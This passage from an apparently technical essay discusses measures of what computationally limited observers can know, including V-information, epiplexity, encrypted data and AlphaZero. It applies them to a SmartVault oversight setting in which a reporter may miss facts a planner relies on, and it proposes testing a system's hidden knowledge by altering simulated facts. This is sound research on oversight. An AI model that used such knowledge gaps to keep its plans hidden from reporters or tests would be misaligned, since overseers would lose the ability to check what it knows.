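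Unlike L-knowledge, V-information also allows for uncertainty. If a clue shows whether a guard is in debt with 95% reliability, and half of all guards are in debt, the clue leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty and so provides about 0.71 bits of information.

The definition doesn't account for how hard a rule is to find. Suppose the army used the same 128-bit key for every message. Some short, fast program contains that key, and the definition uses the best rule in *V* even if nobody could discover it. The encrypted messages would then provide a full bit to an observer who doesn't know the key. The hidden coins of Kearns and colleagues raise the same difficulty.

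The measure is also an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when the observer would have done better to ignore the observation. In the three-variable vault, footage of a diamond lowers the probability of theft from 1% to about 0.9%, so if there has been a theft, the footage provides log₂(0.009/0.01) ≈ −0.15 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate the average reliably from samples when *V* is simple enough, but each sample has to include the true value of *Y*, which nobody has for thefts that went unnoticed.

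Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what a limited observer could learn from a whole dataset. They consider every program that can both generate such data and compute its probability within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it.

The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and a lot of entropy, while a repeating pattern has little of either.

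A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it turns 128 random bits into a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy of such strings is close to the maximum and the epiplexity is almost constant. A network trained on the output would have practically nothing to learn.

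AlphaZero is at the other extreme. This AI system learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. A logically omniscient player would already have known everything AlphaZero learned, because all of it follows from the rules and a short training program, but an observer with limited computation had a great deal to learn. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about the Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computation can simulate every cell, while a limited one benefits from learning which objects appear and how they move.

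Epiplexity measures all the structure in a dataset together, so we can't use it to determine whether a model knows one particular fact. A simple estimate of it is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss on encrypted text never falls, the model has probably learned nothing from that text that would help it predict more encrypted text. But it might still have learned the contents of a message from another source.

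### Does knowledge require cheap access?

Algorithmic knowledge, Aaronson's primes example and V-information all tie what someone knows or can use to what they can feasibly compute. One objection is that any limit on the computation is arbitrary. It would be strange to count a fact as known if it took 10⁹ steps to derive, but not if it took one more. Aaronson accepts that there is no sharp boundary between what people know at once and what they could know after some thought. The definition of algorithmic knowledge doesn't set one either. Its algorithms always finish within one round of activity, but whoever builds the model decides how long a round is.

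Even if the boundary between easy and hard computations is blurred, it can still separate simulating a theft behind a screen from trying every 128-bit key. But the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth doesn't settle where that boundary lies. For example, perfect chess on an ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is fixed, the distinction can't by itself explain why nobody who knows the rules can play perfectly. Aaronson replies that fixed numbers this large rarely make the distinction misleading in practice, but for a single vault it is safer to set a limit on the number of steps.

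Access also depends on tools. Aaronson asks why using pencil and paper should count as a person's own ability if using a computer does not. Halpern and colleagues note that a cryptographic key can be treated as part of an agent's data or as part of its algorithm, depending on the application. *Financial Epiplexity (2026)*, which applies the measure to markets, points out that simulated data can have little structure left to learn once the learner has the simulator's code.

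The natural reply is to specify the whole system whose knowledge is in question. A predictor doesn't know the contents of an encrypted message without the key, but a system that includes both might. For the SmartVault, the relevant tools are the ones its planner can use. If the planner can call a program that factors numbers, a reporter without that program could miss a fact the plan relies on.

A third objection is that we credit people with knowledge they need time to produce. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H but says he knows the name. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. It seems right that Jack knows her name, even if he needs a minute to recall it. But we wouldn't say that a child who has learned the rules of arithmetic knows Fermat's Last Theorem. A plausible limit therefore has to allow some searching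 and reasoning, but not the centuries of mathematics it took to prove the theorem.

Giving a system time to answer makes its knowledge harder to test, because the question may prompt the reasoning that produces the answer. Belardinelli and Schipper discuss this problem through an imaginary conversation between a computer scientist and an economist in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2024). The computer scientist describes implicit knowledge as knowledge a system has but has not yet computed, and proposes to test for it by drawing the system's attention to the claim in question. The economist objects that this would make the implicit knowledge explicit, so the test would change what it was meant to measure.

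The same problem arises with a language model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers. A correct answer shows that the model could work it out, but not that it had done so before anyone asked. The economist suggests testing whether people are aware of a possibility by offering them contracts that differ only in what happens if that possibility occurs, and seeing whether the difference affects their choice. Developers could run a similar test without asking the system anything, by changing one hidden fact in a simulated vault and seeing whether the system's plan changes.
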